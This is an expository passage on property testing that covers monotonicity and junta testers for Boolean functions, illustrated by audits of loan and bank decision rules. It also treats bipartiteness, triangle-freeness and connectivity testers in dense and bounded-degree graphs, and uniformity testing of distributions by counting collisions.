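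An ε-far function needs at least ε·2^n changes, so V is at least ε·2^(n−1). There are n·2^(n−1) edges, so the violated share is at least ε/n, and the edge tester needs on the order of n/ε queries. With 100 inputs and ε = 1%, the share is at least 0.01%. By the table for the clerk's invoices, 29,956 edges are enough for a 5% chance of error. At two queries each, that makes 59,912 queries to a function with about 10^30 possible inputs.

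### Comparing points further apart

The edge tester does badly on the function that outputs the opposite of its first input bit. This function is 1/2-far from monotone, but the only violated edges are those that change the first bit, which make up 1/n of all edges. A tester that changes t zeros to ones at once is t times as likely to change the first bit.

Jumps can be too long. Most strings have n/2 ones, give or take a small multiple of √n, so a jump much longer than √n ends on a string with unusually many ones. The function f can be 1 on all such strings and still be far from monotone. Even a shorter jump can pass over a violation and land where f is 1 again. The pair tester therefore varies the length of its jumps, from a single bit up to roughly √n.

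The upper bound on the number of queries took almost two decades to fall from order n, for the edge tester, to √n. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace this progress, through n^(7/8) and n^(5/6), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved the last bound, which is √n/ε² up to logarithmic factors, and nobody has improved on it since.

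Their proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small the boundary of a set can be. Here the boundary is the set of violated edges. A later, sharper form appears in *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (2026). Suppose we assign each violated edge to one of its two ends, in any way, and let I(x) be the number of edges assigned to x. If f is ε-far from monotone, then the average of √I(x) over all strings x is at least a constant times ε.

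The repair argument bounds only the average of I(x), so it allows a share ε/n of the strings to have about n violated edges each, with no violations anywhere else. Because of the square root, the inequality requires such strings to make up a share of order ε/√n, and a one-bit step from any of them has a good chance of crossing a violated edge. At the other extreme, a share ε of the strings may have one violated edge each. A jump of √n bits from such a string crosses its violated edge with probability of order 1/√n. In both cases, the tester succeeds about once in √n/ε attempts. The second factor of 1/ε arises because the tester must shorten its jumps so that f is unlikely to have returned to 1 by the end.

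Because of that factor, √n/ε² is smaller than n/ε only when n exceeds 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 1%, the simple edge tester is therefore the better choice for any rule with fewer than about 10,000 inputs.

### Why √n is close to the limit

Order √n queries was known to be the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for testers that fix their queries in advance. Adaptive testers might have done much better, because the best lower bound for them was of order n^(1/3). In November 2025, Chen and colleagues nearly closed this gap by proving that for every constant c > 0 there is a distance at which any tester needs order n^(1/2−c) queries, even if it is adaptive and has two-sided error.

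The proof constructs two families of functions that no tester with fewer queries can tell apart. For both, it divides a constant fraction of the strings with close to n/2 ones into a very large number of regions. In the first family, f is constant on each region and monotone overall. The second family uses a single secret variable, and on each region f equals either that variable or its negation, which typically makes f far from monotone. A tester can distinguish the families only by querying two strings in the same region that differ in the secret variable.

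In the simplest construction, a string belongs to a region if it has ones at about √n particular places. Changing many more than √n ones to zeros almost certainly takes the string out of the region, and changing many more than √n zeros to ones takes it out of the middle of the cube. Each new query therefore seems to test only about √n of the n candidates for the secret variable, which suggests a bound of order √n.

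But a tester can get around this by finding variables that play no part in defining the region, then setting them to zero to make room for many more new ones. Against an earlier version of the simple construction, this method reduced the number of queries to about n^(1/4). Chen and colleagues counter it by using the same secret variable in every region and adding several levels of conditions, which alternately require ones and zeros at random places. With 2ℓ levels, their bound is n^(1/2 − 1/(4ℓ+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Two levels give the earlier n^(1/3), and ten levels give about n^0.45.

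Each added level also makes the functions in the second family closer to monotone. The theorem therefore left open whether a tester with, say, n^0.49 queries might exist at ε = 0.1%. Minzer (2025), in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, ruled this out a month later. His method feeds many copies of f into a fixed monotone function, which keeps a monotone f monotone and raises any other f to a constant distance from monotone. This gives a lower bound of n^(1/2−o(1)) at any fixed distance below about 34%. The upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

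A rule with many outputs can be harder to test. In an auction, for example, raising a bid should never make the bidder lose the item. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) shows that testing this condition for all n bidders takes on the order of n/ε queries, even when each query can depend on earlier answers.

These query counts assume that distance is measured over all possible inputs, each weighted equally. Real loan applicants are not spread evenly over those inputs. If distance is measured over actual applicants instead, and the tester knows them only through random samples, testing monotonicity takes a number of queries exponential in n. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) found that letting the tester abstain when the inputs turn out not to be uniform helps only a little. Testers that fix their queries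 in advance still need a number of queries at least exponential in about n^(1/4).

The lender can check a weaker property with a modest number of queries. She samples 299 real applicants and, for each one approved, changes each "no" to a "yes", one at a time. If no approval becomes a refusal, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of her applicants are approved but would be refused after one such change. This limits the violations around real applicants, but it does not show that the rule is close to monotone.

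### Does the function depend on only a few variables?

Testers can also check whether a function is a k-junta, meaning that its value depends on at most k of its n variables. For k = 1, a small addition to the BLR test is enough. Blais (2010), in *Testing Juntas*, points out that only the constant zero and the functions that return a single input bit satisfy both f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) and f(x)·f(y) = f(x·y), so a tester can check both equations at random pairs. For larger k there is no such simple equation, and the tester has to search for variables that affect the function's value.

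The influence of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. For a set of variables, the tester draws a random input, replaces the bits in the set with fresh random bits, and compares the two outputs. The influence of the set is twice the probability that they differ. A k-junta has at most k variables with nonzero influence.

Testing each variable separately would take at least order n queries, but the tester can check many variables together. If we fix the values of any k variables and let the others vary, some share p of the outputs are ones. A function of only those k variables gives the same answer on all these inputs, so it disagrees with f on at least a share p or 1 − p of them, whichever is smaller. Two random settings of the other variables give different outputs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least that smaller share. Averaging over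 the values of the k variables, if f is ε-far from every k-junta, then redrawing all the other variables changes the output with probability at least ε.

The tester keeps a list of relevant variables, empty at first. In each round it draws a random input and redraws every variable that is not on the list. If the output changes, it runs a binary search between the two inputs to find a relevant variable. It switches half of the differing bits and checks the output. If the output has changed, the search continues within that half, and otherwise within the other half, until one bit is left. The tester adds this variable to the list and rejects once the list has k + 1 entries. The tester never rejects a k-junta, and when it does reject, it has found k + 1 relevant variables and, for each, two inputs that differ only in that variable and give different outputs.

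Each search takes about log₂ n queries. To remove this dependence on n, Blais first divides the variables at random into blocks and treats each block as a single variable. The number of blocks depends only on k and ε. The k relevant variables of a junta lie in at most k blocks, so a junta still passes. It is harder to show that a function far from every k-junta doesn't look like one after the grouping. Blais proved that, with high probability, the variables outside any k blocks still have influence at least ε/2. The test makes on the order of k log k + k/ε queries in total.

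### A rule with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a bank says its decision rule uses at most 5 of the 10,000 yes-or-no inputs it receives. An auditor who can query the rule wants to reject it with 95% probability if it is 1%-far from every 5-junta.

She doesn't need to divide the variables into blocks. Each round finds a new variable with probability at least 1%, so about 1,050 rounds give her a 95% chance of finding the six she needs. At two queries per round, that makes 2,100 queries, and six binary searches of at most 14 queries each add 84, for a total of just under 2,200. Using, say, 1,000 blocks would save about four queries per search but weaken the guarantee for each round. Blocks matter for the theory and for functions with far more variables.

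The k log k term is necessary. Sağlam (2018), in *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences*, proved that testing whether a function is the sum of exactly k of its input bits takes order k log k queries, which implies the same bound for testing juntas. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) therefore describes Blais's tester as optimal for constant ε. Testers that fix all their queries in advance need more, of order k^(3/2)/ε up to logarithmic factors, according to *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026).

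For very small ε, a tester can avoid the k/ε term. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, give a tester that uses order k·2^k + 1/ε queries. After finding the relevant blocks, it works out the values of the relevant variables for only about log(1/ε) random strings. It uses sums of these strings as the roughly 1/ε test inputs it needs, and finds the values of the relevant variables in each sum by addition. With k = 5 and ε = 0.1%, this takes 1,160 queries instead of more than 5,000, before constant factors.

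The auditor relies heavily on choosing her inputs. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025) proved in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* that if she has only a random sample of inputs and decisions, testing for a junta takes as many examples as finding the relevant variables. Their formula contains the square root of 2^k. For k = 20 relevant inputs out of 10,000 and ε = 1%, it gives about 1.2 million examples before constant factors, while the auditor's test with chosen queries would need about 6,100.

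### What a nearly correct junta can hide

A rule can pass this test and still use far more than five inputs. Suppose it decides by five permitted inputs, except that it refuses everyone who has one particular combination of answers to 20 other questions. The rule depends on 25 inputs, but only about one in a million possible sets of answers contains that combination. If the rule otherwise approves half of all possible sets of answers, the auditor has about a 0.1% chance of detecting the exception in the 1,050 rounds.

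Among real applicants, the combination may be much more common than one in a million, for instance if the 20 answers together describe the residents of one district. Junta testing handles this much better than monotonicity testing does. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a tester that works when distance is measured under any unknown distribution of inputs, and it needs only about k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors. The auditor can therefore set ε as a share of actual applicants, provided the bank lets her query made-up applications as well as real ones. If the rule would otherwise have approved most of the district's applicants, a test at ε = 1% will probably reject it when the district supplies 3% of all applicants, but may pass it when the district supplies 0.5%.

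The property also doesn't restrict which five inputs the rule uses. A rule that depends only on a single forbidden input is still a 1-junta, so the auditor should read the list of variables her test found, even when the rule passes.

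## Testing graphs

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. It can describe people and their friendships, or computers and the cables between them. For lists and functions, distance was the share of wrong entries. Graphs have two common measures of distance, and a property that can be tested with a few checks under one may require too many to be practical under the other.

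### Two ways to measure distance

In the dense model, the object is a table with a row and a column for each of the n vertices. A query picks two vertices and reveals whether an edge joins them. A graph is ε-far from a property if giving it the property requires adding or deleting more than εn²/2 edges, which is a fraction ε of the roughly n²/2 pairs of vertices. This measure suits graphs that contain a large share of all possible edges. A graph with few edges, such as a network of a million people with a hundred contacts each, counts as nearly empty.

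*Property Testing in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Goldreich and Ron, 2000) introduced a model for graphs in which every vertex has at most d edges. The graph is given as a list of up to d neighbours for each vertex. A query picks a vertex v and a number i and reveals the i-th neighbour of v. Distance is the fraction of the dn places in these lists that would have to change. Each edge takes up two places, so ε-far now means that more than εdn/2 edges would have to change.

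For a million vertices, d = 10 and ε = 1%, that is 50,000 edges. In the dense model, the same ε allows five billion. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Graph Properties in the Bounded-Degree Graph Model*, gives examples of how far apart the costs can be:

| Property | Queries in the dense model | Queries in the bounded-degree model |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | none, as every large graph is close to connected | about 1/ε |
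| Bipartite | polynomial in 1/ε | about √n |
| 3-colourable | polynomial in 1/ε | order n |
| Triangle-free | independent of n, but more than any polynomial in 1/ε | order 1/ε |

### Bipartiteness in dense graphs

A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group. The tester for dense graphs is very simple:

1. Pick s vertices at random.
2. Query every pair of them.
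3. Accept if the graph on these s vertices is bipartite, and otherwise reject.

A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group. The tester picks s vertices at random, checks every pair of them for an edge, and accepts if the graph on those vertices is bipartite. It never rejects a bipartite graph, because a split that works for the whole graph also works for every part of it. It should usually reject a graph on n vertices if more than εn² edges would have to be removed to make it bipartite. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron proved in 1998 that s can depend on ε alone. This is surprising because there are 2^n possible splits, and the sample has to rule out all of them.

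Their idea is to divide the sample into two parts, U and S. Once we split U into two groups, any vertex with a neighbour in U must go in the group opposite that neighbour. So a split of U determines where almost every important vertex goes, and U has only 2^|U| splits.

Take ε = 10% and let U have 250 vertices. In an ε-far graph, every split leaves more than εn²/2 edges inside the groups. Vertices with fewer than εn/4 edges account for at most half of these. Each other vertex has at most a 0.975^250 chance, or about 0.2%, of having no neighbour in U. With probability at least 85%, such vertices therefore account for at most another quarter. That leaves at least εn²/8 edges whose two ends are forced into the same group, however we split U. A random pair of vertices hits one of these edges with probability at least 2.5%.

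Now let S consist of 7,000 random pairs. The probability that they all fail to rule out a given split of U is 0.975^7000, or about 10^−77. There are about 1.8 × 10^75 splits of U, so the chance that any of them is not ruled out is below 2%. The sample has 14,250 vertices, and the argument uses about 3.5 million of the pairs among them. A graph with a million vertices has about 500 billion pairs, and the sample would be no larger for a graph with a billion vertices.

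The best analysis requires far fewer vertices. According to Gishboliner and Shapira, order 1/ε is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and order k/ε is enough to test k-colourability, meaning whether k groups suffice.

### Every tester can be a random sample

A tester for dense graphs could also choose its pairs adaptively, but this helps surprisingly little. Goldreich and Trevisan proved that if some tester for a property makes q queries, the property can also be tested by sampling on the order of q vertices, reading all pairs among them and deciding from the resulting small graph. Such a tester is called canonical.

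The reason is that q queries involve at most 2q vertices, and a graph property doesn't depend on the vertices' names. If we shuffle the names before the test, every new vertex the tester picks is a random vertex. A canonical tester therefore makes at most order q² queries. Raskhodnikova notes that it has one-sided error if the original tester did.

Making a tester canonical at worst squares the number of queries, but some increase can be unavoidable. To test whether a graph has a large clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, the best canonical tester makes order 1/ε⁴ queries, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed clique size. Gishboliner and Shapira report a non-canonical tester that makes only order 1/ε^3.5.

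### Properties that survive deleting vertices

The bipartiteness tester relied on the fact that every subgraph of a bipartite graph is bipartite. A property is hereditary if deleting vertices never destroys it. Bipartiteness is hereditary, and so is being free of triangles or any other fixed pattern. Alon and Shapira proved that every hereditary property has a one-sided tester in the dense model, with a sample size that depends only on the property and ε. The tester accepts if the sampled graph has the property.

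Triangles show why this is hard to prove. Suppose a graph is ε-far from triangle-free. We can collect triangles that share no edges until no more can be added. Deleting all their edges would destroy every triangle in the graph, so we must have collected at least εn²/6 triangles. The graph has about n³/6 triples of vertices. If only εn²/6 of them were triangles, a random triple would be a triangle with probability about ε/n, which is one in 100 million for ε = 1% and a million vertices.

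The triangle removal lemma, due to Ruzsa and Szemerédi, states that a graph ε-far from triangle-free contains at least δn³ triangles, where δ > 0 depends only on ε. A random triple of vertices therefore forms a triangle with probability at least δ, however large the graph is.

The standard proof uses Szemerédi's regularity lemma. By this lemma, the vertices of any graph can be divided into equal groups so that the edges between almost any two groups look randomly scattered. More precisely, the share of pairs joined by an edge is nearly the same between any reasonably large parts of the two groups as between the whole groups. The limit on the number of groups depends on how accurate this has to be, not on n.

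Given such a division, we delete every edge inside a group and every edge between two groups whose connecting edges are few or unevenly scattered. If the division is fine enough, this deletes fewer than εn²/2 edges. The graph was ε-far from triangle-free, so at least one triangle remains. Its corners lie in three different groups, with many evenly scattered edges between each pair. Three such groups contain nearly as many triangles as they would if the edges were random. With T groups of n/T vertices each, the graph therefore contains at least a fixed fraction of (n/T)³ triangles.

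### The price of triangle-freeness

The proof bounds T only by a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height is a power of 1/ε. A tower of height four is 65,536, and one of height five has almost 20,000 digits. Gowers showed that the regularity lemma needs tower-sized bounds. Fox found a proof of the removal lemma that avoids the regularity lemma and reduces the height to order log(1/ε). *Compactness of abundance in asymmetric hypergraph removal lemmas* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as the bound. At ε = 1%, leaving out constants, the tower has a height of about seven, so the sample size, though constant, is larger than the number of vertices in any real graph.

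Part of this query complexity is unavoidable. Take a set A of whole numbers in which no three different numbers are evenly spaced, and three groups of numbered vertices, X, Y and Z. For every number x and every a in A, draw a triangle between vertex x in X, vertex x + a in Y and vertex x + 2a in Z. Now suppose the edges of any triangle in the graph come from a (between X and Y), b (between Y and Z) and c (between X and Z). Then a + b = 2c, so c lies halfway between a and b, which is possible only if all three are equal. The graph therefore contains only the triangles we drew, and no two of them share an edge.

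Behrend constructed surprisingly large sets of this kind. They give graphs that contain few triangles for how far they are from triangle-free, and replacing each vertex with many copies makes such graphs as large as we like. Since a one-sided tester must find a triangle before it rejects, it needs at least (1/ε)^(c·log(1/ε)) vertices for some constant c > 0. This grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, but far more slowly than a tower. Nobody knows where the number of vertices needed lies between these two bounds.

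Someone checking a real graph can still sample random triples, but should report a bound on the fraction of triples that are triangles. If none of 299 random triples is a triangle, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all triples are triangles. Only the removal lemma could turn this into a bound on how many edges must be removed to eliminate every triangle, and the numbers it gives are useless in practice.

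### What is cheap in dense graphs

Gishboliner and Shapira survey which graph properties can be tested with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε. These include properties defined by the existence of a certain partition of the vertices, such as k-colourability, having a clique of a given size, and having a split into two groups with many edges between them.

Alon proved that the number of queries needed to test whether a graph avoids a pattern F is polynomial in 1/ε exactly when F is bipartite. One bipartite pattern is the 4-cycle, a cycle of four vertices. A graph that is ε-far from having no 4-cycles must have at least εn²/2 edges, and any graph with that many edges contains many 4-cycles. Four random vertices, taken in order, form one with probability at least about ε⁴. At ε = 10%, that means 29,956 random quadruples for a 5% chance of error. The result is less impressive than it looks,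 because a large graph without 4-cycles is nearly empty.

If the pattern also prescribes which edges must be missing, the number of queries is polynomial in 1/ε for only a handful of patterns, all with at most four vertices. The 4-cycle is the one type of pattern still undecided. Gishboliner and Shapira lowered its upper bound from a tower of exponentials to an exponential in a power of 1/ε. If the vertices are points in space and polynomial inequalities on their coordinates determine which ones are joined, testing for that structure takes only polynomially many queries, because such graphs have regular divisions with polynomially many groups.

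If a property is testable in the dense model, a tester can also estimate a graph's distance from it, though the known methods can require many more queries than testing does.

### Constraints with many variables

Graph colouring is a constraint satisfaction problem. In such a problem, each variable takes one of q values and each constraint limits the values of k variables. For 3-colourability, the variables are the vertices, q is 3, and each edge requires its two endpoints to have different colours. In the dense model, an instance is ε-far from satisfiable if every assignment violates more than εn^k constraints. The tester samples variables and accepts if some assignment satisfies all the constraints among them.

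The first bound on the sample size was doubly exponential in k. Blais and Seth reduced it to order q·k³/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity*, replaced the factor q with log² q, but their bound, k¹²·log² q/ε⁷, grows much faster with k and 1/ε. For k = 2 and ε = 10%, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, it is smaller than Blais and Seth's only when each variable has more than about 400 billion possible values.

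Such numbers do occur in the theory of interactive proofs, where a "value" can be a prover's entire answer to a question. The older bound is better for colouring and scheduling problems. Both bounds apply only to the number of samples, not to computing time, and deciding whether the sampled constraints are satisfiable can take very long.

### Connectivity in graphs with few edges

A graph is connected if a path of edges joins every pair of vertices. Testing connectivity is trivial in the dense model, because adding n − 1 edges is enough to connect any graph, and that is only 2/n of all vertex pairs. For the bounded-degree model, Goldreich and Ron found a tester whose analysis uses only counting.

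Suppose a network has a million computers with at most ten cables each, and let ε = 1%. If the network is ε-far from connected, 50,000 cable changes are not enough to connect it. How many separate pieces must it have?

Connecting c pieces in a chain takes c − 1 new cables. If every computer in a piece has ten cables, the piece has no free sockets, but removing one of its cables can free two without splitting the piece. So 2c − 1 changes always suffice, and the network must have more than 25,000 pieces. At most 12,500 of them can have 80 or more computers, since 12,500 × 80 is a million. At least 12,500 pieces therefore have fewer than 80 computers, and a random computer belongs to one of these with probability at least 1.25%.

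In general, an ε-far graph has at least εdn/8 pieces with fewer than 8/(εd) vertices. The tester looks for one of them:

1. Pick a random vertex.
2. Explore outwards from it until the search has reached 8/(εd) vertices or has nowhere left to go.
3. Reject if the search ran out of vertices. Otherwise, repeat with a new random vertex.

The test needs 239 starting points for a 5% chance of error. Each search reaches at most 80 computers and reads ten places for each, so the test makes at most 191,200 queries. This limit would be the same for a network of a billion computers. The test rejects only when it has found a group of computers that is cut off from the rest.

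The count assumes that small pieces are both hard to hit and slow to search, which cannot both be true. If the pieces are single computers, each search that hits one ends immediately. If they have 79 computers each, nearly every starting point hits one. Goldreich and Ron therefore combine many short searches with a few long ones, which reduces the number of queries from order 1/(ε²d) to order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With their constants and the customary error of one third, this gives no reduction at ε = 1%, but at ε = 0.1% it reduces 12.8 million queries to about 3.2 million.

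The tester can accept a network that is close to connected but not connected. For example, a network made of two halves with no cable between them needs only one more cable to be connected, and the tester always accepts it.

Triangle-freeness, which takes so many queries to test in dense graphs, is easy to test here for a similar reason. Deleting every edge at every vertex that belongs to a triangle would make the graph triangle-free. This deletes at most d edges per vertex, so an ε-far graph must have at least εn/2 such vertices. With ε = 1%, at least one vertex in 200 belongs to a triangle, so checking 598 random vertices finds a triangle with at least 95% probability. When d = 10, reading each vertex's neighbours and their neighbours takes 110 queries, for a total of 65,780.

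These searches have to be adaptive, because a tester that fixes its queries in advance cannot look up the neighbours of a neighbour. Goldreich shows that without this ability, even testing connectivity takes on the order of √n queries.

### Why bipartiteness needs more than a local search

As Fichtenberger explains, a tester that makes a constant number of queries in the bounded-degree model can do little more than estimate how often each kind of small neighbourhood occurs. That is enough to detect triangles and small pieces. But a graph is not bipartite if it contains a cycle of odd length, and in a sparse graph every such cycle can be too long to fit in a small neighbourhood.

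Goldreich and Ron's lower bound uses two families of graphs. In both, a cycle runs through all n vertices, with n even, and each vertex has one more edge to a random partner. In one family, partners are always an odd number of steps apart on the cycle, so colouring the vertices alternately black and white along the cycle shows that the graph is bipartite. In the other family, partners can be any distance apart, and almost all of the graphs are 0.01-far from bipartite.

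Until a tester finds a cycle, the two families look alike, because almost every answer is a random vertex it hasn't seen before. With q queries to a graph on n vertices, its chance of finding a cycle is at most about q²/n. On a million vertices, a tester that makes 100 queries can tell the families apart with an advantage of at most 1%, and any tester with the usual guarantee needs at least about 580 queries.

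A tester that uses random walks nearly achieves this bound. It picks a starting vertex and takes many walks from it, choosing a random neighbour at each step. If one walk reaches a vertex after an even number of steps and another reaches the same vertex after an odd number, the two walks together contain an odd cycle, and the tester rejects. Otherwise, it tries other starting vertices.

The reason this works is easiest to see in a graph where walks soon end at almost any vertex with about equal probability. Each vertex has one chance of being reached after an even number of steps and another after an odd number. If one chance is much larger than the other at almost every vertex, we can colour each vertex by the more likely of the two, and few edges will join vertices of the same colour, so the graph is close to bipartite. In a graph that is far from bipartite, both chances must therefore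 be substantial at many vertices. Two walks end at the same vertex with probability about 1/n, so about √n walks provide enough pairs for an even and an odd walk to end at the same vertex. The proof for general graphs is much longer and cuts the graph into parts where walks do spread out.

The √n figure leaves out large constants. Goldreich's proof for the easy case uses 25·√(n/ε) walks, which is 250,000 for a million vertices and ε = 1%. Even with only 20 steps per walk, that would take five million queries, more than the three million needed to read the complete neighbour lists for d = 3.

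For 3-colourability, even √n is out of reach, since any tester has to read a constant share of the graph.

### Planar graphs and forbidden minors

A graph is planar if one can draw it on paper without edges crossing. A planar graph stays planar after deleting edges or vertices, or after contracting an edge, which merges its two ends into one vertex. A minor of a graph is any graph that these steps can produce from it. A graph is planar exactly when it has neither of two minors: five vertices all joined to each other, or two groups of three vertices with each vertex joined to exactly the three in the other group.

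A graph can be far from planar even if every small neighbourhood in it is planar. But if a planar graph has at most d edges at each vertex, removing a small share of its edges can break it into pieces whose size depends only on d and ε. The same is true for any other property that deleting vertices or edges, or contracting edges, preserves.

The tester uses such a division without computing all of it. A local procedure finds the piece containing a given vertex from nearby edges and fixed random choices, which keep its answers consistent. The procedure starts with single vertices and repeatedly merges clusters joined by many edges. The tester then checks that few edges run between pieces and that a sample of pieces is planar. A planar graph passes both checks with high probability. If a graph is far from planar, either many edges run between the pieces, or removing those edges leaves pieces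 that are still far from planar.

Goldreich gives the number of queries as (d/ε)^O(log(1/ε)). This does not depend on n, but it is already around 10^16 for d = 3 and ε = 1% if the constant in the exponent is 1. In 2019, Kumar, Seshadhri and Stolman improved the bound to a polynomial in d/ε.

These testers can wrongly reject a planar graph. A one-sided tester, which never does, must find a forbidden minor before it rejects, and that takes at least order √n queries. One-sided testing also takes more queries when the property is having no cycles. In a graph without cycles, the number of edges equals the number of vertices minus the number of connected components. A tester that is allowed to wrongly reject can estimate the edges and components and check whether this roughly holds, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on n. A one-sided tester must find a cycle, which takes order √n queries.

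### New results near the √n line

Two papers from November 2026 show how much a small change in the question can cost in the bounded-degree model.

*A One-Sided Sublinear-Query Tester for Bounded-Degree 2SAT* (Yoshida, 2026) gives a tester for whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has the form "a or b", where a and b are each a variable or its negation, and each variable appears in only a few conditions. The tester uses about n^(1/2+ν) queries, for any constant ν > 0, and order √n is known to be necessary.

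The tester treats each condition as two implications, "if a is false then b must be true" and "if b is false then a must be true". The conditions contradict each other exactly when, for some variable s, a chain of implications leads from s to "not s" and another leads back. The tester follows random chains from s. If one ends at z and another at "not z", it can reverse the second, because "s implies not z" also means "z implies not s", and join the two into a chain from s to "not s". As with bipartiteness, the tester needs to follow about √n chains before two of them match. The hard part is choosing the steps so that matches occur in both directions for the same s.

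With three variables per condition, the number of queries needed rises to order n, as it does for equations modulo 2 in three variables. Yoshida relates the number of queries to the methods that solve these problems exactly. If a problem can be solved by narrowing down the values of one variable at a time, a constant number of queries is enough to test it. Bipartiteness and 2SAT require keeping track of pairs of variables. Fei proved that testing always takes order n queries for problems that can't be solved by keeping track of any fixed number of variables at a time. It is still not known whether all the problems in between can be tested by reading only a vanishing share of the input.

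Peng and Shen (2026), in *Testing for a Large Induced Expander*, study how to test whether a network contains a large, well-connected core, whatever the rest looks like. A core is well connected, or an expander, if every set of up to half its vertices has many edges to the rest of the core. Suppose the core should contain 40% of the vertices. If the tester must reject networks whose largest core has just under 40%, it needs order n queries, because a few hidden edges can decide whether the core is large enough. If it only has to reject networks without even a somewhat smaller and less well-connected core, about √n queries suffice. The tester compares where random walks from different starting points end, since walks that start in the same core tend to end in the same places. It also works for the full 40% if it only has to reject networks that are ε-far from having even a less well-connected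 core of that size.

### Networks with a few very large hubs

Many real networks fit neither model. Suppose a network has a million accounts with ten contacts each on average, but one account has 100,000. The bounded-degree model then requires d = 100,000. At ε = 1%, a network counts as far from a property only if more than 500 million edges would have to change, which is 100 times the five million edges this network has.

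A third model avoids this by measuring distance as a share of the edges actually present. Chen and Yoshida (2019), in *Testability of Homomorphism Inadmissibility*, use a version of it for databases, in which a tester can draw random records, including random records that match given entries, and count the matches. They show which forbidden patterns a one-sided tester can check with a constant number of queries. These are exactly those whose records, once the pattern is simplified as far as possible, have no cycle of links, in a sense the paper defines. For example, a constant number of queries is enough to check that no order belongs to a customer in a blocked country, because the records form a chain. Checking that no three companies own shares in one another in a circle takes a number of queries that grows as a power of the size of the database.

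## Testing a distribution from samples

A bank texts its customers six-digit login codes, from 000000 to 999999, and all million codes should be equally likely each time. An auditor can request as many codes as she likes, but she can't look up how likely a particular code is. She is testing a probability distribution on N = 1,000,000 items, and each code she receives is an independent sample from it.

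This access is much weaker than what the testers for lists and graphs had, because the auditor can't choose where to look. As Canonne (2015) notes in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, the only thing the auditor can decide based on earlier draws is when to stop. One-sided error is also impossible. A fair generator can produce any sequence of codes, even the same code a thousand times in a row, so a tester that never rejects a fair generator can never reject anything.

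### How far apart two sources are

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each item. A generator that never produces a multiple of four but is otherwise fair has a distance of 25% from uniform, because a fair generator produces a multiple of four a quarter of the time.

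*Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2024) gives several reasons for this choice. If someone sees one draw and has to guess which of two sources it came from, the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 minus the distance, and the best guessing rule achieves this minimum. Processing a draw also can't increase the distance. So if the bank's generator is within 1% of uniform, the probability of any outcome in a system that uses one code changes by at most one percentage point compared with a truly uniform generator. The guarantee weakens with repeated use because these differences can add up over 100 codes.

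Some other distances, such as the square root of the sum of squared differences in probability, are easier to estimate but less informative. If one generator produces only even codes and another only odd ones, their total variation distance is 100%, but their distance by this other measure is just 0.002. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) warn of such cases in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*.

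Total variation can also be too strict. Canonne notes that no test in total variation is possible if the draws are real numbers and nothing is known about their distribution.

### Counting repeats

The auditor can test for uniformity by counting collisions, meaning pairs of draws that show the same code. If the generator is fair, two draws collide with probability 1/N. For any other source, write the probability of item i as 1/N + dᵢ. The dᵢ add up to zero, so the collision probability is

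Σ(1/N + dᵢ)² = 1/N + Σdᵢ².

If the source is ε-far from uniform, the absolute values of the dᵢ add up to at least 2ε, so their average is at least 2ε/N. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so Σdᵢ² is at least N·(2ε/N)² = 4ε²/N. The collision probability is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/N.

Suppose ε is 25% and the auditor draws 20,000 codes. They form about 200 million pairs, so she expects about 200 collisions from a fair generator and at least 250 from an ε-far one. She rejects if she counts 225 or more. The count from a fair generator has a standard deviation of about 14, so she wrongly rejects a fair generator about 4% of the time. The ε-far generators with the fewest expected collisions make half of the codes three times as likely as the other half. She wrongly accepts such a generator about 5% of the time.

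For general m, N and ε, the gap between the two expected counts is about 2ε²m²/N, and the standard deviation for a fair source is about m/√(2N). The gap exceeds the standard deviation by a fixed factor once m is of order √N/ε². Learning the whole distribution to accuracy ε takes order N/ε² draws, or 16 million here before constant factors. The auditor uses 20,000 draws and sees at most 2% of the codes.

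A full proof also has to bound how much the collision count varies when the source is not uniform. If draws 1 and 2 agree, they probably show one of the likelier items, which makes draw 3 more likely to agree with them. Canonne first bounds this effect crudely and gets 13√N/ε⁴ draws, or 3.3 million in the example. A more careful calculation reduces this to the order of √N/ε², because sources that make the count vary a lot also produce many extra collisions.

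In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) calculates how well the best possible test performs when N is large. By his formula, holding both errors to 5% takes about 1.16·√N/ε² draws. For the bank's codes, that is 18,600 draws at ε = 25% and 11.6 million at ε = 1%. When the number of draws is fixed, the best test amounts to counting collisions, so a more sophisticated test would save the auditor very few draws.

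### What the count notices

The collision test is much more sensitive to some faults than its guarantee suggests. Suppose the generator sends the code 123456 one time in a hundred and is otherwise fair. Its distance from uniform is only about 1%, but 20,000 draws will contain about 200 copies of that code, which add almost 20,000 collisions.

The test can also miss predictable codes. A generator that counts upwards from 000000 passes because it produces no repeats in its first million codes. The calculation assumed independent draws, and these aren't independent, so the auditor should be suspicious of a count far below 200 as well.

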